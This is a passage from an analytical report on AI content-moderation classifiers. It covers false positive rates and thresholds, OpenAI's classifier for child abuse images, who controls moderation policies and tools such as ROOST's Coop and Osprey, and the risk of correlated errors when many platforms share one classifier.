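Cutting the false positive rate from 2% to 0.2% improves precision on the balanced test set by less than two points, but on the example platform it reduces wrong flags from 199,000 to 19,900 a day. A small test can't measure such a low rate reliably. On 500 harmless texts, a classifier with a 0.2% false positive rate would make one error on average, but might well make none or three by chance.

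A classifier can score well on a test and still be wrong about most of the posts it flags on a platform where violations are rare. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) at the games platform Roblox compared GPT-4o's verdicts with those of human experts while building a classifier. GPT-4o reached an F1 of 85.6%, with a recall of 90.4% and a false positive rate of 9.3%. These figures imply a precision of about 81% on their test data. If the error rates stayed the same but only 0.5% of posts were violations, precision would be about 5%.

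A second stage can remove many of the wrong flags. Suppose the fast classifier catches 98% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of allowed posts. It then sends 546,500 of the 10 million posts to the policy-reading model. If that model confirms 92% of the violations and 4% of the allowed posts, the pipeline produces about 45,000 correct flags and 19,900 wrong ones, a precision of 69%. The pipeline also needs far less computing power than running the policy-reading model on every post. In Majumdar and colleagues' test, Gemma 4 judged about 49 posts a minute. At that speed, a platform would need about 142 copies of their set-up to judge 10 million posts a day, but only eight to judge the posts flagged by the first stage.

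This calculation is probably too favourable. The allowed posts that reach the second model are those the first wrongly flagged, such as a reply that quotes a slur to condemn it, and the same features may cause both models to err. If the second model wrongly confirmed 20% of these posts instead of 4%, precision would fall to 31%. An operator should therefore measure the second model's error rate on posts that the first has flagged, because a random sample would understate it.

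### The threshold as a policy choice

The table shows what raising the threshold might do to the first classifier above, with invented error rates for the two higher thresholds.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Wrong flags | Missed violations | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 90% | 2% | 199,000 | 5,000 | 18% |
| 0.80 | 75% | 0.2% | 19,900 | 12,500 | 65% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 0.02% | 1,990 | 25,000 | 93% |

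Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 spares about 24 allowed posts for each additional violation that stays up, but raising it from 0.80 to 0.95 spares only 1.4. Whether either change is worthwhile depends on the rule. Many people would accept the first for mild insults and reject it for threats against children. Users would find the platform much stricter at 0.50 than at 0.95, although the written policy could stay the same.

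If the scores are accurate probabilities, an operator can work out the threshold from how bad it considers each kind of error. Let W be the cost of wrongly removing an allowed post and M the cost of leaving up a violation. For a post with a probability p of breaking the rule, removal has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W and leaving it up has an expected cost of p × M. Removing it is therefore better when

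p > W / (W + M)

An operator who thinks a missed violation is nine times as bad as a wrongful removal should remove posts that score above 0.1, while one who thinks a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a missed violation should remove only those above 0.8. A classifier's supplier can measure its error rates, but not how bad each kind of error is for somebody else's community. These thresholds assume that the score is an accurate probability of a violation. Many classifiers' scores aren't, so the operator first has to label a sample of its own posts and check how often those with a given score break the rule.

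A mistaken flag usually does more harm on a platform than in a chatbot, and is harder to undo. Someone whose question is wrongly refused can rephrase it a few seconds later, but if a platform removes a warning about a flooded road, restoring it two days later is of little use to its readers. After repeated flags, people can also lose their accounts, along with the friends and customers they reach through them. Ponak and colleagues recall an early case in which a filter locked people out altogether. In 1996, residents of Scunthorpe in England couldn't sign up for the internet service AOL because its profanity filter reacted to four letters in the town's name. A chatbot's mistake can sometimes be worse than a platform's, for example when it wrongly turns away someone in a crisis.

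A mistaken flag does more harm on a platform than in a chatbot, but this doesn't automatically justify a higher threshold, because a missed violation also does more harm there. A threat that the classifier misses may reach thousands of people. If the harm from a mistaken flag (W) and the harm from a missed violation (M) are both ten times as high as in a chatbot, the threshold W / (W + M) stays the same.

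However, higher stakes make human review worthwhile for more posts. Suppose either error is ten times as bad as using a moderator's time to check a post, and the moderator is always right. If a check counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss without one is the smaller of 10p and 10(1 − p), so a check is worthwhile when p is between 0.1 and 0.9. If either error is 100 times as bad as a check, the range widens to between 0.01 and 0.99.

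In practice, the number of moderators a platform can pay for may determine which posts it reviews, and therefore which violations stay up. Suppose the platform in the table removes posts above 0.95 automatically and has moderators check the other flagged posts. If a check takes 30 seconds and a moderator works seven hours a day, checking everything between 0.50 and 0.95 would take about 258 moderators. Starting at 0.80 would take about 36, but nobody would then check the 7,500 violations that score between 0.50 and 0.80 unless users reported them.

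An operator can avoid a fixed lower threshold by ranking posts. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* describes Google's Content Safety API, a service that assigns images and videos a priority for review. Moderators can start with the highest priority and work down the list until they run out of time. The cut-off then varies daily with traffic and the size of the team.

### OpenAI's classifier for images of child abuse

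On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a classifier for images of child sexual abuse. Platforms normally look for such images by hash matching, which compares an upload with digital fingerprints of images people have already identified, so it can't find new ones. A classifier estimates from the picture itself whether it shows abuse, so it can also detect new photographs and AI-generated images. OpenAI's tool returns a separate signal for images that may be AI-generated.

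OpenAI developed the tool with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that receives reports of such material. The partnership allowed OpenAI to train and test the model on restricted data from past cases. OpenAI offers the classifier free, but only to organisations it has vetted. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), an applicant must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST built the classifier into Coop at launch so that a small service without its own review system could qualify.

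Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, making a flagged image about twice as likely to show abuse. The existing tool may be the classifier from Thorn, a child-protection organisation, that OpenAI had earlier described running on uploads.

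The second result follows from the first. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 showed abuse, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100, raising precision from 10% to 19%. The published comparison gives only the ratio, so precision could equally have gone from 1% to 1.9%. The improvement mainly benefits reviewers, who have fewer images to look at, and people whose innocent pictures are no longer reviewed; it doesn't mean that OpenAI finds more abuse.

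The images in this evaluation came from uploads to ChatGPT. AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) notes that results may differ on other services and that OpenAI requires expert review because a score alone can't establish that an image shows abuse. A photo-sharing site for families would have far more harmless pictures of children on beaches and in baths than a chatbot does. The classifier's precision could be much lower there, even if it ranked images equally well on both services.

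Three partners also tested the classifier. Reviewers at fal, which hosts models for generating images and video, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit, the moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. These percentages measure different things. The first is close to precision at a high threshold. The second depends on invideo AI's rules for banning people, so it doesn't mean that the other flags were wrong. The third is recall for one kind of image.

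OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document describing how the classifier works and where it fails, on the day of the announcement. The most serious weakness it disclosed was a racial gap in detection. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups.

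Human review can't close this gap, because reviewers see only the images the classifier flags. Lowering the threshold would probably catch more of the missed images, but it would send more innocent pictures to reviewers. The size of the gap on a real platform is uncertain, since it depends on how closely the test set resembles what people upload. Rodriguez and colleagues also point out that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, which is what the classifier responds to. They call on OpenAI to find the cause and show improvement. Two of the five authors work for ROOST, which distributes the classifier, but the figures they criticise come from OpenAI.

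Other suppliers of such classifiers haven't published comparable figures, so an operator can't tell whether switching tools would help. ROOST adds that OpenAI's classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI hasn't tested it on video. A service that hosts mostly video would have to run its own evaluation before relying on the scores, but this is difficult because possessing the test material is a crime in most countries.

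### Which platforms use these tools

Suppliers often name well-known platforms when they announce a safety tool, but a named platform may only have tested the tool or may use a different part of the system. The table shows which kinds of evidence exist for each of the main examples.

| Organisation | Tool | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| fal, invideo AI and SafetyKit | OpenAI's image classifier | Test results from each partner |
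| Discord | gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI names it as an early tester |
| Discord and Bluesky | Osprey | In production, but Osprey is a rules engine |
| Bluesky | Coop | Off Protocol names it as a user, without details |
| Roblox | Roblox Guard 1.0 | A published model and test results on chatbot exchanges |
| Meta | Llama Guard | Released by Meta for screening chatbots |

The partner tests of OpenAI's image classifier are the best evidence here that an AI company's classifier works outside its own products. However, fal and invideo AI help people generate media and SafetyKit sells moderation, so none of the three partners is a social network. Discord's early testing of gpt-oss-safeguard shows interest in the model, but doesn't show that Discord adopted it. Meta's release of Llama Guard likewise doesn't show that Meta uses it to judge posts on Facebook or Instagram.

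Roblox did the reverse, using rules written for people to build a classifier for chatbots. It built Roblox Guard 1.0 on Llama 3.1, a general language model from Meta, and presents it as a filter for what users ask a language model and what the model answers. Its 25 categories come from the rules for Roblox's own users and include asking for donations and directing people off the platform, which AI companies' taxonomies usually leave out.

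Nandwana and colleagues trained the model on more than 384,000 examples, all taken from public datasets or generated by language models. Their test set has 2,872 exchanges in which Roblox staff tried to make a chatbot misbehave. At least two of three experts had to agree on each label. Only 14 of the exchanges involve child exploitation and 13 involve spam, so the test can't measure performance on either very accurately. It also can't show how well the model would judge what children write to each other in a game.

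Ponak and colleagues do recommend other Roblox models for that purpose. Their guide's design for live chat combines PolicyLM with Roblox's classifier for personal information and with Sentinel, its detector for early signs of child grooming. The design is advice to other operators and doesn't show that a platform runs the whole combination.

Osprey has the clearest record of large-scale use. In slides from 2026, ROOST reports that Osprey handles more than 45 million events a day at Bluesky and far more at Discord, and that Matrix.org, which supports an open messaging network, also uses it. Discord cites more than 360 million users on platforms that use open-source safety tools. That figure counts everyone on those platforms and doesn't show how many of their posts a classifier has judged, since Osprey can run on rules about links, account ages or posting speed without calling a language model.

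There is less evidence of Coop's use. Off Protocol names Bluesky as a Coop user, but in the same interview Bluesky's Alex Garnett says its human moderators work all day in a different program, Ozone. Garnett had just set up a trial copy of Coop to see how it worked. Shen mentions another adopter that spends less than $200 a month running Coop, with millions of messages passing through it. This suggests that small services can afford the software, though the figure may not include moderators' wages.

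Garnett also says that AI doesn't decide who gets banned from Bluesky. ROOST's slides report that the first set of Osprey rules there produced over 100,000 automated enforcement actions a day, about 0.2% of the events Osprey handles. Both statements can be true because people write the rules and an enforcement action can be milder than a ban. But at that volume, moderators are unlikely to check each action before it takes effect. If 1% of the actions were mistaken, the rules would wrongly affect about 1,000 posts or accounts a day, even if no language model were involved.

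## Who can change the criteria

Several decisions determine whether the town forum keeps or deletes a post: how the rules are worded, which harm categories are used, how the model's training examples are labelled, where the threshold is set, what happens to flagged posts, and whether their authors can object. An operator that switches to a policy-reading classifier gains control of the wording and most of the categories. The supplier still controls the training labels, and users gain a say only if the operator gives them one.

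### Who controls each part

Legislators set part of the taxonomy, because some content, such as images of child sexual abuse, is illegal in most countries whatever a platform's rules say. Standards bodies offer lists that suppliers can adopt or change. Meta took its categories for Llama Guard 2 from MLCommons but left out elections and defamation. An operator can ignore a category it doesn't need, but can't reliably add one the model never learned. For example, a developer tried to make Llama Guard 2 catch questions about Goldman Sachs and couldn't get it to do so reliably.

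Suppliers have almost exclusive control over the training labels. OpenAI trained its 2022 moderation model partly on its customers' prompts, but OpenAI decided which prompts were violations. An operator that has a model's weights can train the model further on the operator's own labels, but this takes engineers and a lot of data.

The supplier of a fixed-category classifier also writes its policy. If a classifier instead takes a written policy as input, its operator can write the policy or let the moderators of each community write their own.

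The operator usually sets the threshold, but a supplier can change its effect by retraining a hosted model. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing it, and researchers who relied on the scores found that their results had changed. Suppose a forum hides comments that score above 0.8, and a retrained model gives an insult 0.76 instead of 0.83. The insult now stays up, although nobody at the forum has changed anything.

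Some policy-reading models return a label instead of a score, so operators have to control strictness through the policy's wording rather than a threshold. The sample spam policy in OpenAI's guide has four grades, from allowed to malicious, and an instruction to lower the grade by one when a case is unclear. An operator that changed "lower" to "raise" would get stricter moderation without changing the definition of spam.

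The operator also chooses what action to take and normally handles appeals. Coop, ROOST's review software, has a function for appeals. A successful appeal restores one post, but the classifier will keep making the same mistake unless somebody changes the policy, the threshold or the model. Chakrabarti and colleagues want future versions of CoPE to learn from appeals. That would give users some indirect influence over the criteria, though somebody else would still decide which appeals were right.

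The table shows who controls each part in three common arrangements, leaving aside what the law requires.

| | Hosted service, fixed categories | Open-weight model, fixed categories | Open-weight model, written policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | Supplier | Supplier, unless the operator retrains the model | Operator |
| Training labels | Supplier | Supplier, plus any the operator adds | Supplier, plus any the operator adds |
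| Policy text | Supplier | Supplier, though some models accept edited categories | Operator, or moderators it appoints |
| Threshold | Operator, but the supplier can change what a score means | Operator | Operator, through a score or the wording |
| Action | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Appeal | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Updates and withdrawal | Supplier | Operator, for the copy it runs | Operator, for the copy it runs |

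The last row assumes that the operator runs the model on its own machines. Chakrabarti and colleagues point out that most advanced models need hardware that small platforms and community moderators don't have. A small forum may therefore rent an open-weight model from a hosting company. If that company raised its prices or dropped the model, the forum could move the same model to another host, whereas a customer of a closed service would have to find a different model.

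### "Bring your own policy"

OpenAI and ROOST promote gpt-oss-safeguard as a model that lets its users control the rules. OpenAI states that "the developer always decides what policy to use". In *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, ROOST calls the approach "bring your own policy" and argues that organisations no longer have to adopt OpenAI's standards. In *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, Ponak similarly argues for running safety tools on one's own machines under one's own policy.

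Chakrabarti and colleagues' best argument is about speed. If members of a town forum start posting a councillor's home address, the owners can add a clause that afternoon instead of waiting for a retrained model. They also argue that many more people in trust and safety (moderation and related work) can write policy than can do machine learning. A platform can also try out several versions of a rule before adopting one, or apply different rules in different countries.

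They also hope that communities with different values will write different rules, so that people become "participatory citizens" of the places where they talk online. But they acknowledge that this depends on who adopts the models, which they can't predict. Forums could also all copy the same policy, even though the technology would allow each to write its own.

OpenAI's sample spam policy may not suit every forum that copies it. It gives each text one grade for any spam it contains and another for whether it asks for spam to be written. The second grade makes sense for a chatbot, but on a forum for marketing students, "Write a sales blast message with 10 links" might be a homework question, and the policy grades it as a request for spam. The policy also counts "Check out my Shopify course" as spam, though such posts might be welcome on a forum for small traders. Its definition of bulk messaging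 depends on whether someone has sent similar messages before, and a classifier that receives one post at a time can't detect this.

An operator can change every line of the sample policy, but one who lacks the time or confidence to edit it ends up applying the judgement of the people who wrote the guide. Comparing the policies that forums use with the published samples would show how often this happens.

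Writing a good policy from scratch is hard. Chakrabarti and colleagues describe binocular labelling, their method of removing ambiguities, as time-consuming even though software did most of the labelling. They suggest that the need for precise wording may be an advantage, because people must then spell out their criteria instead of assuming that everybody shares them.

However, some rules work partly because they are vague. Members of a small choir's chat group may understand "be kind" without a definition. If the group turns it into a list of banned insults, the classifier can apply the list consistently, but it will miss the member who sarcastically replies "Brave choice" to every recording. The group would then be enforcing a narrower rule than the one its members agreed on.

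For a long policy with several categories, OpenAI suggests compressing each policy to between 300 and 600 tokens. Meta's rules come to roughly 35,000 tokens. If Meta split them into 25 policies of 600 tokens each, it would have to cut more than half the text. Whoever made the cuts would decide which exceptions to keep, while users would still see only the full version. An operator can avoid this mismatch by publishing the text it gives the model, though spammers would read it too.

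OpenAI's guide also suggests testing alternative definitions on live traffic. This lets an operator check whether a new clause catches too much before applying it to everyone. But during the test, the platform could remove one person's joke and leave up the same joke posted by someone else that day, with nothing in the published rules to explain why.

An operator also has little chance of finding out which criteria remain in the model's weights. Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* (2025) welcomed the release of gpt-oss-safeguard as a step towards shared safety tools, but noted that OpenAI had not published the policies and examples behind its own safety systems. A forum can download the model, but can't look up how OpenAI's experts interpreted "harassment" when they judged the training examples. Ponak and colleagues warned operators about models that ignore a community's policies,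 and announced a workshop for October 2026 where people could run one policy through several models to see where the verdicts differed.

Despite these limits, the claim is largely right for organisations with someone to write and test policies. For a volunteer who pastes in the sample policy, the change from a fixed taxonomy may be small.

The claim also concerns only operators, because by "the developer" OpenAI means whoever builds the service, not the people who post there. If the forum's owners ban criticism of themselves, a policy-reading model helps them enforce the ban.

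### Licences and withdrawn services

A licence can also limit control. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*, the model is released under the Apache 2.0 licence and a separate usage policy. Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, lets people use, modify and share the model, and the supplier can't revoke that permission at will. ROOST describes the release as a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". This is true of copies already downloaded, but OpenAI could still stop improving the model or offer its successor only as a hosted service.

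Chakrabarti and colleagues favour giving the supplier more control. They released CoPE under an OpenRAIL licence, which restricts what people may do with a model, and they recommend a version that lets the supplier restrict or update the model if a user breaks the terms. This gives the supplier legal grounds to act against a government that uses the model for mass surveillance. It also gives the supplier a say over legitimate communities, because somebody has to decide what counts as a breach. If the model runs on the user's own computer, the supplier would probably have to go to court to enforce the terms, while the supplier of a hosted service can close the user's account.

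A hosted service can also close, as Perspective will after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw accepted requests for access and higher usage limits only until February 2026. It won't directly help users move to another tool, but it notes that other tools inspired by Perspective exist.

A publisher that depends on Perspective will need a new threshold if it switches to another classifier. If it now hides the 2% of comments that score above 0.8, it could set the new tool to flag 2% as well, but they might be different comments. The safest approach is to run both tools on the same comments, read those they classify differently, and then choose the new threshold. From January, this will be possible only for comments that already have a Perspective score. Researchers have saved scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which will help with checking old findings but can't show how Perspective would have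 scored a new comment.

Jigsaw's customers had time to prepare, unlike those of Smyte, a company that checked content for other platforms until Twitter bought it in 2018. Citing TechCrunch, Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* (2025) reports that Twitter cut off Smyte's customers 30 minutes after announcing the purchase. Those customers included the fundraising site GoFundMe and Discord, which then had to build its own safety tools.

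In July 2025, ROOST bought the technology of Cove, a moderation company whose customers included Notion (ROOST, *Coop is now a Digital Public Good*, 2026). Customers couldn't run Cove's product themselves, so ROOST spent several months rebuilding it as Coop, a version they can run. A forum that installs Coop can keep using it even if ROOST closes. But suppliers still control some of the classifiers that connect to Coop. OpenAI, for example, decides who may use its classifier for images of child abuse, so a forum could lose the classifier that sends those images to its review queue, even though Coop would still work.

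### Who governs and funds ROOST

ROOST is a US non-profit that began at Columbia University. At its launch in February 2025, ROOST's *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative* (2025) announced more than $27 million for its first four years. The founding partners include OpenAI, Google, Discord, Roblox, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and several foundations. The announcement doesn't show how much of the money came from companies. Platformer noted that Meta, Reddit and Snap were not partners at launch. ROOST's *Partnerships* now also lists Bluesky, Microsoft, Mozilla and Wikimedia as non-founding partners.

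ROOST's *Meet Our Team* lists ten board members. The co-chairs are Clint Smith, Discord's chief legal officer, and Eli Sugarman of the Hewlett Foundation. Another member works on child safety at Google. The others include Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's minister of digital affairs, Mark Surman of Mozilla, and ROOST's own president, Camille François. Discord and Google, which helped to found ROOST, therefore employ two of the ten members.

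Three of the eight members of the committee that guides ROOST's technical work are employed by Roblox, Discord and OpenAI, and the Roblox engineer is one of its two chairs. According to ROOST's community documentation, the board appoints this committee, so the moderators who use the tools don't elect it. François, in *ROOST Welcomes Inaugural Board of Directors to Guide Mission and Long-Term Governance*, presents the board as the anchor of ROOST's independence and promises tools that are "community-governed". In its formal structure, ROOST is closer to a charity with expert advisers than to a body that its users govern.

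ROOST has administrative control of its code repositories, but anyone can copy the code and develop it separately, which is known as forking. This is the main protection for platforms that use the code, and ROOST calls it "a very real check" on its control. Forking protects a company such as Discord, whose engineers know Osprey well, more than a forum with only one technician.

ROOST doesn't write content rules. *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, stresses that each platform makes its own policy decisions. But ROOST can influence those decisions through its guides and defaults. It wrote the guide to gpt-oss-safeguard with OpenAI, one of its funders, so its praise for the model deserves some caution. Coop also shows a form for every outside classifier that describes how the classifier works and where it fails, and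 leaves fields visibly empty if the supplier hasn't filled them in. This default puts pressure on suppliers, including those that fund ROOST, to publish more about their tools.

### Rules set by users and communities

Some platforms already let their users set part of the criteria. Chakrabarti and colleagues contrast Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, which apply one central set of rules, with Reddit, Mastodon and Bluesky, which leave more of the rule-making to their communities.

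Since 2024, Bluesky has allowed anyone to run a labelling service. Its operators choose the labels and attach them to posts or accounts, by hand or with a classifier. Users who subscribe to the service choose, for each label, whether to hide the content, show it behind a warning or ignore the label. For example, XBlock labels screenshots from other social networks for people who are tired of seeing them. Community control can add categories like this one, which AI companies' taxonomies are unlikely to include.

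A label from a separate service affects only that service's subscribers, and an author who disagrees can appeal to the service. A bad labelling service therefore does less damage than a bad rule for the whole platform, but labelling services also offer less protection than platform-wide rules. If a service labels threats against a woman, its subscribers may no longer see them, but everybody else will, including people who might act on them. Bluesky still decides which posts and accounts to remove from its own service, and users of its official app can't unsubscribe from its moderation.

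On Reddit, volunteer moderators write rules for each community, or subreddit, in addition to the company's rules for the whole site. They can enforce some of these rules with AutoModerator, a program that acts on posts that match conditions the moderators have written, such as a banned phrase or a very new account. Jhaver and colleagues (2019) studied how moderators use it and argue that automation moves human work instead of removing it, because people still have to watch the system, review appeals, explain decisions and adjust the rules. A classifier that reads a written policy could apply rules that are too complex for AutoModerator's conditions, but the volunteers would still have to do most of that work.

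Reddit can also take the moderators' power back. In June 2023, thousands of subreddits closed in protest against new charges for access to Reddit's data. The charges threatened outside apps that some moderators relied on. Reddit told the moderators, who could write the rules for posts in their communities, that it would replace them if they kept those communities closed.

Direct votes have worked badly on very large platforms. Facebook once let its users vote on changes to its site policies, but treated the result as binding only if 30% of users took part. In the last vote, in December 2012, about 670,000 people voted and most opposed the changes, which included ending the votes. Facebook had more than a billion users, so turnout was below 0.1%, and the company adopted the changes. A town forum with 400 members could meet the same threshold with 120 votes.

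A platform can also ask a representative sample of people to discuss a question before they give an opinion. Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab did this in December 2022 with more than 6,000 people from 32 countries, on the subject of bullying and harassment in virtual reality, especially in members-only spaces. Participants answered a survey, read briefing material, discussed the options in small online groups, questioned experts and then answered the survey again. Unlike a quick poll, this method records what people think after hearing objections. But Meta chose the subject and kept the final decision.

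A small forum could use such a discussion to write the policy its classifier applies. Members might each judge 50 borderline posts, discuss the ones they disagreed on and agree on a wording. The owners could then run the classifier with the new policy on the same posts and report how often its verdicts matched the members' decisions. This would be a better test than a vote on the wording alone, because people who agree on a sentence about "insults" may disagree about half the posts it covers. The majority would still choose the rules for the minority, possibly including rules about how to talk to members of that minority.

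### Private rules and public standards

The first argument for letting operators set their own rules is that people can choose forums whose rules suit them. A knitting forum can delete posts about elections without claiming that such posts are harmful, because its members came to talk about knitting. A support group for people who have stopped drinking can ban photographs of wine. A government could not reasonably ban either kind of post everywhere, so a single public standard would have to allow both, and the two groups would lose what makes them useful. People who dislike a forum's rules can go to another forum or start one.

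Choosing which posts to show and which to leave out resembles an editor's work, and the US Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) largely treated it that way. On this view, a state that dictated a platform's criteria would be interfering with free expression, even if it did so in the name of protecting users.

Those who want public standards reply that leaving is often unrealistic, because someone who leaves a large network may lose their customers, family photographs and local flood warnings. The unelected owners of such a network decide what millions of people can say to one another. David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, argued in a 2018 report to the Human Rights Council that companies should base their rules on international human rights law. Under that law, a restriction on speech must be clear enough for people to follow, serve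 a legitimate purpose and go no further than necessary.

Classifiers that read a written policy make the first of these conditions easier to meet, because a clause that a model can apply consistently is often clearer to people too. They do not ensure the other two, since an instruction such as "Delete every post that mentions the strike" can be clear and still fail both.

Human rights law also leaves much undecided. Two platforms could follow it in good faith and still disagree about whether the Bluesky post about punching Nazis is a threat. If a public body settled every such question, it would hold the same power that critics object to companies having, and a later government might use that power against its opponents.

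One compromise is to let operators choose most of their rules but set public standards for how those rules are applied, such as requiring published criteria and a working appeal. This would suit the knitting forum if the requirements were light enough for volunteers. It wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to the rule itself, such as a striking worker whose posts a dominant network deletes under a clearly published ban. The argument for limiting the rules themselves is strongest in that case, because the worker has nowhere else to reach the same people.

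## When many platforms use the same classifier

A drama club posts a notice on four platforms that says "Come and watch us murder Julius Caesar on Friday." Suppose each platform's classifier wrongly removes 5% of harmless posts. If the four classifiers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all four remove the notice is 0.05⁴, or about 6 in a million. If all four platforms use the same classifier at the same threshold, they all make the same decision, so the chance that all four remove the notice is 5%, which is 8,000 times as high.

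Sharing a classifier doesn't increase the total number of wrongful removals. If people post a million harmless texts on all four platforms, the platforms make about 200,000 wrongful removals with or without a shared classifier. With independent errors, about 185,500 texts disappear from at least one platform, but only about 6 disappear from all four. With a shared classifier, 50,000 texts disappear from all four and the rest stay up everywhere, so fewer authors lose a post, but those who do can't publish it on any of the four platforms.

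The calculation assumes that the wording is identical, that all four platforms run the same version of the model and that nobody reviews its decisions. If three platforms remove 5% of harmless posts but the fourth sets a higher threshold and removes only 1%, the share of harmless posts removed from all four falls from 5% to 1%.

Real classifiers' errors usually fall between fully independent and identical. The table shows how many harmless posts in a million all four platforms would remove at different correlations between their errors, where 0 means independent and 1 means they always err together. The result also depends on where the correlation comes from. In the middle column, the platforms copy a single verdict some of the time and otherwise decide independently. In the last column, some posts are easier to misjudge than others (the chance of error follows a beta distribution).

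| Correlation | Platforms sometimes copy one verdict | Posts vary in difficulty |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 460 |
| 0.5 | 25,000 | 13,700 |
| 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between errors makes removal from all four platforms more than 70 times as likely as it would be if the errors were independent. The same reasoning applies to missed violations. A scammer who finds a wording that gets past a shared classifier can use it on all four platforms, although the supplier can also fix the classifier for all four at once.

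### Algorithmic monoculture

Farmers who all plant one variety of a crop can lose the whole harvest to one disease. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, applied this idea to employers who rank job candidates with the same algorithm. They showed that the employers can collectively hire worse people than if each used its own judgement, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any one employer. When two firms share a ranking, the firm that picks second takes the next name on a list with the same mistakes. If it made its own ranking, it would assess the remaining candidates independently.

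This loss arises because employers compete for the same people. Platforms don't compete to remove posts, so that part of the argument doesn't apply to moderation, but the effect on the rejected person does. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes a concern that Creel and Hellman raised in 2022 about "systemic exclusion", in which one algorithm shuts somebody out of every opportunity. An arbitrary rejection by one employer is a nuisance, but the same rejection by all of them can leave a person without work.

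Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure this. They divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems' errors were independent. A result of 1 means the errors overlap no more than they would by chance. The drama club's four platforms with a shared classifier would score 8,000.

In one experiment, researchers used US census data to train several models to predict different things about the same people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. In some sets, all the models were trained on the same records. In others, each model was trained on separate records from the same population. In general, the models that shared records failed the same individuals more often, though their error rates were almost the same as the others'. An operator comparing accuracy figures wouldn't notice the difference.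 The overlap in failures was also larger for individuals than for racial groups, so a check for group bias could miss it too.

Using different models reduces the number of people excluded everywhere but doesn't prevent such exclusion. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all the firms had used the same model, 75% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20% received none. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3% (0.75²⁰). Some of the applicants rejected by every firm were probably unsuitable, just as some posts deserve removal from every platform.

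Monoculture can also benefit applicants. In a fuller simulation, where each person could take only one job, those who received offers got jobs they liked better when all the firms used one model. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a serious risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it studies. Neither result is much reassurance about moderation, because a platform has room for every harmless post. Removing the drama club's notice doesn't give anyone else a better place to advertise.

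### Equally accurate models that disagree

Some of a classifier's mistakes depend on chance during training. For *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) took the most accurate of eight popular toxicity classifiers on Hugging Face and trained its underlying model 40 times on the same data. They changed only the random seed, which sets some of the initial weights and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions whose accuracy was close to the original's.

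For 34.2% of the test posts, at least two of the 35 versions gave different verdicts. Two versions picked at random disagreed on 8.3% of the posts. In a second experiment, with 16 versions of another classifier, these figures were 23.9% and 6.9%. Conflicting verdicts were somewhat more common for posts attacking LGBTQ people (about 35%) than for misogynist or misandrist posts (about 30%). The versions also disagreed on some posts on which all the human annotators had agreed.

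On a typical disputed post, about 86% of the versions gave the same verdict, so Gomez and colleagues exaggerate the randomness when they compare such a classifier to a judge who flips a coin. The 34.2% figure also depends on how many versions they trained, because a single dissenting version makes a post count as disputed. The 8.3% figure is a better guide to what happens when a supplier replaces one version with another. About one verdict in 12 would change with no gain in accuracy, though probably fewer on ordinary traffic, because several test sets contain posts chosen to be difficult.

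When four platforms use the same version of a classifier, an accident in one training run can get someone's post blocked on all four. If the platforms used different versions, that person could often post elsewhere. An update can also change overnight whose posts are blocked by chance. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found undocumented changes of this kind in how AI companies' systems moderated chatbot answers.

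Retraining on the same data doesn't make errors independent, however. On DynaHate, a test set designed to challenge classifiers, the original model was right only 58% of the time. If two versions with that accuracy erred independently, they would disagree about 49% of the posts (2 × 0.58 × 0.42). The retrained versions disagreed about 8.4%. Assuming that they were about as accurate as the original, the correlation between their errors was

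1 − 0.084 / 0.487 = 0.83

and any two versions shared about 90% of their mistakes. A platform that trained its own copy from the same base and data would therefore gain little independence.

### How much current systems differ

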